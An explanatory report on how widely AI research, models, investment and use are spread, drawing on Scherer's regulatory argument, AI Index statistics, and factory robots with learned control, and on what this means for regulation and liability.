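# How Widely AI Research and Use Are Spread, and What This Means for Governance

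## What does it mean to call AI development diffuse?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to machines that perform tasks that would require intelligence if a person did them. Companies, universities and governments in many countries develop AI, and it runs inside products as different as factory robots and search engines. AI development is diffuse when the work is spread across many people, organisations and countries, and no single body directs it. Legal scholars have argued since at least 2010 that this spread makes AI very hard to govern, because regulators cannot find everyone involved and no government has authority over all of them. The usual reply is that the most capable systems come from a handful of visible firms, which depend on a few suppliers. Both positions can sound right, partly because people use "diffuse" to mean several different things.

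### Basic terms

Most current AI uses models, which are programs that learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model passes data through layers of connected nodes, and that each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. When the model makes mistakes on examples during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the results. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, and others can download, run and change these open-weight models.

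Training takes computing power, or compute. Developers measure the total in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. In the stage that uses the most compute, the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Models that need this much compute are general-purpose, meaning people can adapt them to many unrelated tasks. Developing a leading one from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

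An AI system combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat window, a content filter or access to the web. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that contains several models. The developer is the organisation that builds a model or system, and the deployer is the one that puts it to use. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT. When a shop answers its customers through a chatbot that runs on another firm's model, the shop is the deployer and the other firm is the model's developer.

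Lawyers also distinguish regulation by when it applies. Ex ante regulation comes before release, for example as a licence or a safety test, and ex post regulation comes after harm, usually as a lawsuit for damages. A licensing office has to know in advance who is building what, whereas a court can wait until an injured person sues but then has to find someone to hold responsible.

### Four kinds of spread

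AI work can be spread across developers, countries, uses or the components of a single system. An argument that holds for one kind of spread may fail for another.

Biological design tools, AI models that help scientists design proteins and other molecules, are an example of diffuse development. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) describes many groups building them around the world, often in academic or start-up laboratories. By contrast, the White House's voluntary commitments on advanced AI started in 2023 with seven companies. A similar agreement for biological design tools would need many more signatories to cover the field. Regulators would therefore spend more time and money checking compliance, and developers would take longer to agree on good practice.

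The number of countries where AI is developed matters separately from the number of laboratories. One statute can cover a hundred laboratories in the same country, while governing two laboratories in different countries may take two statutes or a treaty. The language models that Bengio and colleagues give as examples include Apertus from Switzerland, Command A from Canada, EXAONE from South Korea, Mistral from France and Qwen from China, as well as American models. Spread across countries makes regulatory arbitrage possible, which means moving work to a country with weaker rules to avoid stricter ones.

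AI uses can multiply even when there is only one developer. The report by Bengio and colleagues lists Google's Gemini models as language systems, image generators and robotics systems. Even if a government knew everything about how Google trains Gemini, it would still have to decide which agency should oversee a Gemini robot on a factory floor.

An AI product can contain components from different firms without the customer knowing. In March 2026 the American company Cursor released Composer 2, a model for writing software. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), the launch announcement did not mention that Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, a model by Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company. A Cursor executive said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute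 and Cursor's own training for the rest. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*, Kimi is a Chinese model, and Cursor also depends on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with which it competes.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the scale. Starting with 36 large model providers, the researchers searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 for links between organisations, such as supply, investment and partnership. They found about 9,700 organisations in more than 13,000 documents, or 4,520 after dropping those that appear only rarely. The count includes investors, customers, universities and public bodies as well as AI developers. It is also incomplete, since the searches were in English, ran from San Francisco and started from the biggest firms, so a small laboratory with no ties to those firms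 would probably not show up. Cen and colleagues see resources and control concentrating at the top of the supply chain while use expands rapidly at the bottom, so AI can be concentrated in one sense and diffuse in another.

### Scherer's argument

The classic statement of the case comes from the American lawyer Matthew Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Scherer's subject is public risk, a term for dangers that come from mass production, reach large numbers of people and lie mostly outside the control of those exposed to them. (He uses the loose definition of AI given above and cheerfully admits that it is circular, since experts have not agreed on a better one.)

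The activities that created public risks in the twentieth century needed substantial infrastructure. A nuclear plant or a car factory costs so much that only governments and large corporations could build one, and the people who ran it had to be on site. Regulators therefore had little difficulty identifying who was responsible and where they were. AI research and development is different, Scherer argues, because it can be discreet, diffuse, discrete and opaque.

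Scherer uses "discreet" to mean that the work needs little visible infrastructure. He quotes the law professor John McGinnis's claim in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that "institutions no richer than colleges" do AI research. McGinnis was arguing against Bill Joy, a former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who wanted humanity to give up the technologies that could lead to machines with general human abilities. McGinnis replied that nobody could verify such a ban. A nuclear bomb involves relatively few technologies and takes resources that most groups other than states lack, whereas there are many possible routes to AI and a researcher can pursue them in a garage. McGinnis limited the point to "current levels of technology", meaning those of 2010.

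Scherer thought that AI development did not require even a college's resources, since anyone with a reasonably modern computer or smartphone and an internet connection could contribute to a project from a dorm room or the lobby of a train station. It is hard to dispute that people can contribute this way. But building a capable system is a bigger undertaking, and the ease of contributing is little evidence of how much it costs to build one.

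Scherer uses "diffuse" more narrowly than is usual, to mean that the people working on a single component may be far apart and may belong to no common organisation. His example is scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code for the programming language Python. Contributors send their changes to GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, and had made more than 18,000 by 18 April 2015. On 2 April alone, nine users made nineteen changes. Scherer's note gives locations for six of them, taken from their profiles: two in Switzerland, two in France, one in the United States and one in India. Contributors can also work anonymously. The project has kept growing. In 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, counted about 29,000 changes by 3,100 authors.

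The example is better evidence that the labour is scattered than that nobody is in charge. The scikit-learn website mentions "a large group of people, all across the world", but it also names a team of maintainers and refers to a written procedure for decisions. A government that wanted something from the project would know whom to contact, but it would have far more trouble reaching the people who download the code and build something else with it.

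This is roughly the problem of discreteness, in which separate people make the parts of a system in different places and at different times, without consciously coordinating. The author of a piece of library code often cannot know who will use it or for what. Scherer writes that few AI systems, if any, are wholly the work of their own developers, because free and off-the-shelf parts are cheaper. In 2016 he was referring to code libraries and commercial hardware and software. Ten years later, Cursor used an entire existing model in this way.

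Opacity concerns how much outsiders can find out about a product. A car has about 30,000 parts, but its designers, parts makers and mechanics understand how those parts interact. Much commercial software, by contrast, is secret, and outsiders cannot easily work out how it operates from the finished product. Both the customers who use an AI system and the firms that build further products on it may therefore miss its defects.

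### What Scherer concludes from it

Diffuse development makes ex ante regulation harder mostly because AI work can cross borders. The participants in a project may live in several countries and have no contract with one another, so if one country restricts its own citizens, participants elsewhere can carry on and the project may hardly change. A large firm is easier to find, but Scherer argues that AI work has such a small physical footprint that the firm could move it offshore if the rules at home became too intrusive. He expected many firms to do so because each advance in AI brings a competitive advantage. This forecast depends on low moving costs, so it becomes weaker if the work comes to need expensive equipment that a firm cannot easily set up elsewhere.

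The philosopher John Danaher reviewed the argument in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and thought diffuseness and opacity were the most serious of the four problems. He imagined a team with members in America, Europe, Asia and Africa who form no recognisable organisation and use their separation to evade regulation. He thought only global coordination would deal with such a team, and he had little confidence in it given the record on climate change and nuclear proliferation.

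Blame is hard to assign in ex post regulation, partly because of the technology itself. C-Path, a program for analysing breast-cancer tissue, showed that the tissue around the cancer cells predicted a patient's prospects better than the cells themselves, contrary to prevailing medical opinion. Developers want systems that produce such unexpected answers. Under ordinary negligence law, however, people are liable only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen, and a court may hesitate to say that the designer of such a system should have foreseen what it did.

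The number of people involved makes this worse. It can seem unfair to blame someone who wrote a component years before anybody conceived of the system that caused the harm, or a user who had no way of seeing how the system worked. Even if several parties deserve blame, the court still has to divide it among them.

Scherer did not consider this an insurmountable problem, since courts worked out long ago how to apportion liability when defective parts from several companies end up in one car. The comparison is less reassuring for general-purpose models. An engineer can examine a faulty brake separately from the rest of the car, but when one firm fine-tunes another's model (trains it further for its own purpose), the two firms' contributions cannot be separated in this way. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) makes this point and predicts longer and more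 expensive lawsuits as a result. Systems designed for one task cause less trouble, because the work on them, from data collection to model development, is usually closely integrated.

Another obstacle is that the organisation with the legal duty may not know about the danger. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons: a supplier may keep what it knows confidential, it may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when technologies from different suppliers interact. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds the same "many-hands problem" in the European Union's AI Act, which assigns duties according to an organisation's role. A deployer that must oversee an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little human supervision) can do little if it lacks the technical means to monitor or override the agent's actions.

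Scherer's conclusion about blame depends less than his others on there being many developers. For example, Composer 2 involved only two main companies, yet Cursor's customers did not learn from the launch whose model they were using.

### Scherer's qualification

Scherer argues that these difficulties need not defeat regulation. People can develop AI in scattered and inconspicuous ways, but that does not mean most development will happen like that, and investment patterns in 2016 suggested otherwise. Google had paid $500 million for DeepMind, a British AI company, in January 2014, and had made more than a dozen AI and robotics acquisitions in two years. IBM, Facebook and Microsoft also had major projects. AI research might therefore become concentrated where the public risks of the twentieth century had been, in "large, highly visible corporations" that regulators and courts can readily identify.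 Scherer's own proposal, a certification scheme backed by liability rules, would have little effect without such defendants.

This is a prediction about the most significant advances. It could come true even if thousands of small groups went on building modest systems. It also does not cover how many products would use the big firms' models, or how many other companies would modify the models before they reached those products.

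Scherer thought large organisations would have an advantage anyway, because they have more money and more skilled staff, but that it would matter most if computing power turned out to be crucial. To illustrate, he cited an estimate that the human brain performs 10¹⁸ operations per second. On the figures in his notes, that is about thirty times the speed of the fastest supercomputer of 2015 and twenty million times that of a typical laptop of 2012. Governments, state-owned enterprises, large research institutes and big corporations operated most of the world's fastest machines. If that continued, Scherer wrote, national governments and large corporations might for many years be the only ones able to build "strong AI", machines with something like general human abilities. His forecast therefore depends on advanced AI needing computing power on a scale that few can afford, and on that power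 staying in few hands.

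## Who does AI research and who uses the results?

Data gathered since 2016 support both Scherer's forecast about large companies and his point about scattered contributors. Companies released nearly all the prominent AI models of 2025, while university researchers wrote most of the papers and programmers in many countries started millions of software projects. AI therefore looks more concentrated when measured by prominent models than by papers or software projects.

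Most of the figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics by the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). The table gives the American and Chinese shares of six things people commonly count. Some of the percentages are calculated from Stanford HAI's totals, and the row for papers leaves out papers with no known country.

| What is counted | United States | China | Both |
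|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 53% | 32% | at most 84% |
| All recorded models, up to 2025 | 44% | 23% | 67% |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 12% | 74% | 86% |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | 83% | 4% | 87% |
| AI projects on GitHub with at least 10 stars, 2025 | 32% | 11% | 43% |
| AI papers in computer science, 2024 | 12% | 29% | 41% |

The two countries have more than four-fifths of the notable models, patents and private investment, but only about two-fifths of the papers and the better-known software projects.

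### Models

Stanford HAI takes its list of notable models from Epoch AI, a research group whose staff pick them by hand. Under the criteria in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model can qualify if it has more than 5,000 citations or more than a million monthly users, or if it was the best model of its time at some task of genuine interest. It can also qualify if it cost more than $1 million to train or more than 1% of the training cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher. Staff may also add models that they consider historically significant or just as notable for some other reason.

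On 12 February 2026, the list had 95 notable models for 2025. Companies built 87 of them, and companies and universities together built five. Academia alone built one, and other kinds of organisation built the remaining two.

Of the 95 models, 50 had a link to the United States and 30 to China. Together that makes 84%, but the true share may be lower because a joint American and Chinese model counts for both countries. Stanford HAI links a model to a country if the paper introducing it has at least one author from an institution there. South Korea came third with five models, and Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each.

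OpenAI had the most models on the list with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. Together, these three companies had 44% of the list. Adding Anthropic's seven models and xAI's five brings the share to 57%. The list is therefore less concentrated by company than by country, and a government that dealt only with the top three companies would miss more than half of the models.

Universities still do this work, but now mostly with partners. Tsinghua University in Beijing worked on four of the 95 models. Academia built only one of the 95 alone, so at least three of Tsinghua's must have been joint projects.

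These totals are provisional because Epoch AI can take months to add less prominent models, though it tries to add the most prominent ones within days. The web version of Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) now gives 59 American and 35 Chinese models for 2025. The United States still has about 63% of the two countries' combined total on either count.

A more serious problem is that the criteria favour rich companies. A model counts as notable if it cost a lot to train or has many users. When a model comes in several sizes, Epoch AI prefers to list the one that used the most compute. Its coverage is best for language and vision models and probably worse in specialised fields, so many of the biological design tools that small laboratories build would be missing. The 44% is a share of prominent releases, and the three companies' share of all AI development must be far smaller.

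Epoch AI's full database is less selective and had 3,545 models on 13 June 2026. In its policy chapter, Stanford HAI counts 1,618 American models up to the end of 2025, 849 Chinese ones, 666 from Europe and Central Asia, 330 from the rest of East Asia and the Pacific, 125 from Canada, 74 from the Middle East and North Africa, 21 from South Asia and two from Latin America. Some models must count for more than one region, because these figures add up to 3,685, more than the whole database held several months later. On this count, the combined American and Chinese share falls to about two-thirds, which is probably still too high because models from other countries are less thoroughly documented. The count includes no models from sub-Saharan Africa, although researchers there have built several for African languages.

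### Papers and patents

Academic research is much more widely spread. Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI papers in computer science for 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013. It finds them by running a classification program on OpenAlex, an open database of academic publications, and includes only work in English. Among papers whose authors' institutions are known, 68% came from academia, 12% from government bodies and 11% from industry. Industry's share is higher in the United States, at about a quarter, and government's share is higher in China, also at about a quarter.

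China had 17.8% of all the papers, Europe 11.1%, India 7.6% and the United States 7.3%. India's lead over the United States may not mean much, because 39% of the papers have no known country. That share rose sharply in 2024, probably because of changes in the database. The United States' share of papers fell by three percentage points that year, but its share of citations barely changed, so missing addresses may explain some of the fall.

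The most influential papers come from fewer places. Of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, 46 had an American author and 41 a Chinese one, and some had both. In 2021 the figures were 64 and 33. Academia also has the most papers in this group. Industry's contribution fell from 19 papers in 2022 to six in 2024, although its share of notable models was growing. This may be because companies are publishing less of what they learn. Developers also withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

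AI patents show almost the opposite pattern from AI papers. Patent offices granted about 131,000 AI patents in 2024, up from fewer than 4,000 in 2010. China had 74% of the 2024 total, the United States 12% and Europe 3%. These shares may reflect patent law and incentives as much as invention, since standards differ between countries. Of the citations that later patents make to AI patents, 52% go to American patents and 30% to Chinese ones. Citations are also an imperfect guide, because inventors tend to cite patents from their own country.

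Patent subjects give some evidence of how AI spreads into other industries. Denmark's AI patents have unusually little in common with American or Chinese ones, because so many concern wind power and other forms of energy. A Danish regulator would find much of the country's AI work in the energy industry.

### Software and the people who write it

Stanford HAI counted 5.6 million AI projects on the code-hosting site GitHub in 2025, up from 1,549 in 2011. There were nearly 59,000 projects for every notable model released in 2025.

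Most AI projects on GitHub are personal or experimental, and few people look at them. Only about 207,000, or 4%, have at least ten stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. The United States had 32% of these projects in 2025, down from nearly 80% in 2011. Europe had 24%, China 11%, India 5% and the rest of the world 28%. China's true share must be higher, because many Chinese programmers use domestic sites such as Gitee. American projects have about 43% of all the stars, so attention is more concentrated than authorship.

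However, people can take part and still depend on the large companies. Many GitHub projects build on existing models, and a programmer in Nairobi whose application sends questions to ChatGPT relies on OpenAI.

The people are harder to count. Stanford HAI uses data from Zeki, a company that identifies AI researchers and developers from their papers, datasets and models. Zeki found about 220,500 in the United States in 2025, 50,500 in India, 48,500 in Germany and 34,400 in Britain. The 21 countries on Stanford HAI's chart have about 523,000 in total, 42% of them in the United States. The data leave out China, so they cannot be used to calculate any country's share of the world total.

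Switzerland and Singapore lead with about 110 AI researchers and developers per 100,000 people, compared with 65 in the United States. The number of researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. If that continues, more of them will work under other governments' laws.

### Governments as funders, buyers and developers

Private investment in AI is even more concentrated than the production of notable models. In its chapter on the economy, Stanford HAI puts private investment in AI companies at $344.7 billion worldwide in 2025. American companies received $285.9 billion of this, Chinese companies $12.4 billion and British companies $5.9 billion. New companies are more widely spread. The United States had 56% of the 3,499 that received their first funding that year. Most deals were for less than $50 million, but OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round.

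Public spending on AI in the United States is small compared with private investment. Stanford HAI found about $20.4 billion in federal grants, contracts and similar agreements for AI from 2013 to 2024, against $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone. For a fairer comparison within one year, federal agencies spent about $5.9 billion in 2024, while private investment was about $110 billion, judging by its 160% growth in 2025. That is nearly $19 of private investment for every federal dollar. The real gap is wider, because the private figure counts investment in companies but not what firms such as Google spend from their own revenue.

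The federal government mostly acts as a funder of research. Grants made up $5.1 billion of the 2024 total. The Department of Health and Human Services and the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American university science, each provided roughly 40% of the grant money. The government made more than 22,000 grants between 2013 and 2024, with a median of about $304,000. A grant of that size is large for a university laboratory but very small for a company training a leading model. Conditions attached to research grants would therefore affect many academics but barely affect the firms at the top of Epoch AI's list.

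In 2024, the Department of Defense accounted for about $600 million, or 74%, of the $810 million that federal agencies spent on AI contracts and similar agreements. It provided only about 2% of the grants, so its share of all the federal AI spending that Stanford HAI found was about 12%. The figures come from a public procurement database, so secret projects are probably missing.

European governments awarded about $3.7 billion in AI contracts from 2013 to 2024, including $1.6 billion by Britain, $505 million by Germany and $320 million by France. These figures are hard to compare with the American ones because they leave out grants, and many show the maximum a government might spend under a contract rather than what it spent.

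In China the line between public and private money is much less clear. The government invests through guidance funds, which it sets up to earn returns while serving its strategic aims. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Private investors put in $131.8 billion between 2013 and 2025. The periods differ, but it would clearly be wrong to conclude from the private figures alone that the United States spends 23 times as much on AI as China does.

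Governments also develop AI or pay for their own models. Government institutions write about an eighth of AI papers, and Stanford HAI lists publicly backed supercomputers in every region it covers. Chile's Latam-GPT, the United Arab Emirates' Falcon models and Singapore's SEA-LION are national or regional projects meant to reduce dependence on foreign models. But OpenAI and the chip company Nvidia are helping to build much of what governments call national AI infrastructure, so a state that pays for a national model can still depend on a foreign firm.

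### Businesses and people that use AI

The share of businesses that use AI is about a quarter, more than half or nearly nine-tenths, depending on the source. The US Census Bureau, which has the broadest sample, gives the lowest figure. Every two weeks it asks businesses of all sizes whether they used AI in any of their functions in the previous two weeks. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts the results, the share that said yes rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026.

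Large firms use AI more than small ones, though the difference is smaller than one might expect. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six of the surveys up to early October. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 40.7% used AI, compared with 23.3% of firms with one to four. The smallest firms were slightly more likely to use AI than those with five to 19 employees. A rule for every business that uses AI would apply to many very small firms, few of which have a compliance department.

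Comparisons over a longer period are unreliable because the Census Bureau has changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI "in producing goods or services", and about 12% of the largest firms said yes in September 2025. By February 2026, under the broader question, about 30% did. Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", and it is unclear how small firms will answer.

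Other surveys give higher figures because their respondents are different. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey from May and June in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations used AI regularly. More than a third of those respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, so the result is weak evidence about small businesses.

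Payment records don't depend on what people choose to report. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, states that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product by September 2026. The data come from Ramp, a payments company, and cover only its American customers, so "all businesses" is too broad. Benaich gives the exact share as 55.9%. Payment data also miss employees who use free tools.

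None of these percentages measures how much people use AI. A firm where one manager drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has handed its customer service to AI, although the risks are quite different. More than two-thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI regularly, but average use was 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The survey dates from early 2026 at the latest, and use has grown since.

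Individual use of AI has spread to every region, but unevenly. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimated that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of 2026. The share was highest in the United Arab Emirates, at 70.1%, and was above 30% in 26 economies. Microsoft's estimate for the second quarter was 18.8%, according to IT之家's Chinese-language summary, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The average was 28.8% in the richer countries of the "Global North" and 16.2% in the "Global South", and the gap was growing.

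Microsoft bases its estimates partly on anonymised activity from more than a billion Windows devices and adjusts for other devices (Campus Technology, *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist*, 2026). The estimates are probably weaker where most people go online by phone. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) gives a much higher figure of 53% for adoption of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), but also ranks the United States 24th, at 28.3%. The 53% can hardly be a world average if only 23 countries are ahead of the United States.

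A country's rank in AI use has little to do with whether it builds the models. The United States produces more notable models than any other country, but it ranked 21st in Microsoft's second-quarter estimate of AI use, at 33.0%, compared with 64.3% for Singapore. Most governments whose citizens use AI heavily therefore have few or no leading developers at home, so they have to regulate its use or persuade others to regulate its development.

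Research papers, software projects, skilled people and everyday use are thus widely spread, while prominent models and private investment are not. Patents are concentrated by country, but that is weak evidence of how many organisations hold them. The adoption surveys count customers but don't record whose models they use, so thousands of businesses relying on the same three or four suppliers would look as widely spread as thousands that had each built their own models.

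## How does AI enter factory robots, and who regulates them?

Factories used robots for decades without any AI. An industrial robot is usually a jointed arm that welds, paints, stacks or moves parts, and an engineer programs every movement. Factories have adopted machine learning gradually, at first mostly to interpret camera images and only recently to control the robots' movements. Safety rules for the arms are much older than the learned software, so factories are a good place to see whether existing law works for AI supplied by several firms.

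### From programmed to learned motion

An engineer programs a conventional robot arm by moving it to each position with a handheld control, saving the position and adding instructions such as "close the gripper". The controller calculates the angle each joint needs and drives the motors. Sensors measure the actual angles, and the controller corrects errors many times a second. The arm can return to the same point to within about a tenth of a millimetre, but the controller corrects only the arm's own position. If a part lies five centimetres from where the engineer expected it, the gripper misses it. Factories therefore use trays, clamps and feeders to present every part in the same way.

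Machine learning makes some of this equipment unnecessary. A trained vision model can find parts that aren't in a fixed position. Inspection models trained on pictures of good and faulty parts look for scratches or bad welds, often without moving anything. Other software learns movements from human demonstrations or from trial and error in simulation. The newest kind is the vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary words into movement commands.

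Suppose a robot has to take a metal bracket from a bin of loose ones and put it in a tray. A camera above the bin records colour and depth. A trained model outlines the brackets it can find, and other software estimates the position and angle of one near the top. Engineers have already measured where the camera is relative to the arm, so the controller can convert the bracket's position into the arm's coordinates. The software compares possible grips, rejects any in which the fingers would hit the bin, and plans a path. The arm moves, the gripper closes, and a sensor checks whether anything is between the fingers. If not, the camera takes another picture and the robot tries again.

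Only the recognition step here requires machine learning, and engineers can write the rest by hand. A VLA model replaces most of these steps with a single trained network that keeps adjusting its commands as the arm moves and new images arrive. Nobody writes a rule for approaching a bracket, so an investigator has none to check after an accident.

General-purpose models can now also do some of this work. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, a study for the data company Toloka, Toropov (2026) compared several ways of controlling a two-armed robot. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts at the harder object-selection test when it controlled the robot directly from camera images, compared with 30% for conventional control software. But when the model could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded in just 25% of attempts at an easier test. Each attempt with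 direct control cost about $5, which is far too expensive for a task like moving one bracket.

Skills learned on one robot can also transfer to another. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that two types of robot, one of them a humanoid, could do tasks it had shown only to a third type during training. Carolina Parada, its head of robotics, told The Next Web (*Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*) that the aim was to "build the intelligence layer that can be used by every robot". If that succeeds, robot arms from dozens of manufacturers could depend on the same few models.

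### Counting robots

According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, and installed just over 600,000 during the year. China installed 354,000, or 59%, followed by the United States with about 38,500, Japan with 36,200, South Korea with 30,000 and Germany with just under 25,000. Those five countries account for about four-fifths of installations. China installed almost 60,000 more robots than in 2024, roughly equal to the worldwide increase, so installations in the rest of the world barely changed overall.

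Germany's 41% share of the European Union's installations implies that the EU installed about 60,000 robots, or a tenth of the world total. European rules also affect foreign manufacturers, who must follow them to sell in the EU, but most new robots go to factories outside Europe and the United States. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of the robots installed in China.

Robot counts don't show how many robots use AI, because the usual international definition of an industrial robot covers automatically controlled, reprogrammable machines that move along at least three axes, whether or not they use learned software. An arm that has repeated one weld since 2012 counts the same as one that runs a VLA model. The federation says AI makes robots more capable but doesn't say how many use it, and there seems to be no reliable worldwide figure. One would be hard to compile, since a factory can add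 a camera and a trained model to an old arm without buying a new robot.

Nearly nine in ten of the 5 million robots in use at the end of 2025 were already there when the year began, and Google DeepMind announced its first Gemini Robotics models only in March 2025. Most of the robots therefore probably still repeat programmed motions, some with help from trained vision. The share that runs VLA models must be tiny, though it could grow quickly if the models prove reliable on production lines.

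### Two tests from November 2026

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action (VLA) model on 10 November. The company had tested it with the carmaker Mercedes-Benz and the American robot maker Apptronik. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the trial on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids took loose metal brackets from bins and sorted them into containers. Gemini Robotics ER kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96% of the time.

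This is impressive for a humanoid on a working line, but it is hard to say how close it comes to what a factory needs. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the line. It is also unclear what counted as a success. If the 96% applies to single brackets and a car needs ten, the robot would fill only about two in three trays without a mistake (0.96¹⁰ is about 0.66). Mercedes-Benz and its partners describe the project as a proof of concept.

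The robots had also been trained for this job. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) quotes Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that performance improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and fell only slightly on the real line. Results varied much more on other tasks. In the laboratory, the model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts and folded trousers in 40%, while the earlier model failed every attempt at both. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives July figures for the earlier model on Apollo, which picked up objects from a table 68.4% of the time and from the floor 45.7% of the time. A regulator could not infer from the 96% success rate how well the same robot would perform at another station in the plant.

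The second test, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), put general-purpose models in control of a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

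GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 had 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol had 41. Astra made no mistakes on the most factory-like task, fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. But across all the models, only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Factories use many rigid parts, and these models handle such parts far better than soft or awkward objects when the parts arrive where the robot expects them.

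*全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, from the Chinese outlet 新智元, describes a simulated contest in which four general-purpose models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space. All four did worse than one specialised model at physical tasks such as opening doors and pouring, and poor camera images lowered all their scores.

However, these results go out of date quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five benchmarks and measures the share of their tasks that the best system can finish in at least four out of five attempts. That share grew from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then reached 43% by November. Nine of the ten highest-ranked systems were less than three months old.

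### Who shapes one installed robot

A factory rarely buys a robot that is ready to work. One company sells the arm and its controller, and another may supply the vision software or the model that chooses the movements. An integrator, a firm that specialises in setting up robots, then adds the gripper, fences and sensors and connects everything to the production line. The factory's owner decides what the robot does, who works near it and when to install new software.

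EU machinery law assigns different duties to these organisations. The table follows the new Machinery Regulation, except for the owner's duties to staff, which come from workplace law.

| Organisation | What it decides | Main safety duty in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Arm maker | Reach, strength, speed and built-in stops | States which requirements the arm meets and how to install it safely |
| Software or model supplier | How the robot recognises parts or chooses movements | Has a manufacturer's duties if it sells software that performs a safety function |
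| Integrator | Layout, gripper, fences, sensors and speed limits | Usually counts as manufacturer of the finished machine and certifies it |
| Factory owner | Tasks, staffing, maintenance and updates | Provides safe equipment and training, and may become the manufacturer by changing the machine |

A factory owner may supply training data and part of the robot maker's capital as well as the workplace. Silicon UK's *Mercedes-Benz Trials Humanoid Robots From Apptronik* describes an earlier trial in which Mercedes-Benz taught Apollo robots by having people operate them remotely. The carmaker had also bought a stake in Apptronik worth tens of millions of euros.

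Of the parties in the table, the model supplier has the fewest legal duties relative to its influence. If its software only chooses how to pick up brackets, and separate equipment keeps people safe, the supplier may have few direct duties under machinery law. The integrator has to assess the whole installation, including a model it did not train and cannot easily inspect.

### Who answers for an injury

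When a robot injures someone, the factory owner is the easiest organisation to find. In the United States, workers' compensation normally pays the injured employee without requiring proof of fault. In return, the employee usually cannot sue the employer, but can still sue the company that made or installed the robot.

In 1979, in one of the first known deaths involving an industrial robot, a machine that moved parts around a storage area struck and killed Robert Williams at a Ford plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. He had climbed into the storage area to fetch parts by hand. His family sued Litton Industries, whose subsidiary had made the system, and a jury awarded them $10 million. The jury had one main supplier to consider, but with a modern robot, lawyers might have to establish whether the arm, the AI model, the layout of the work cell or a later update caused the injury.

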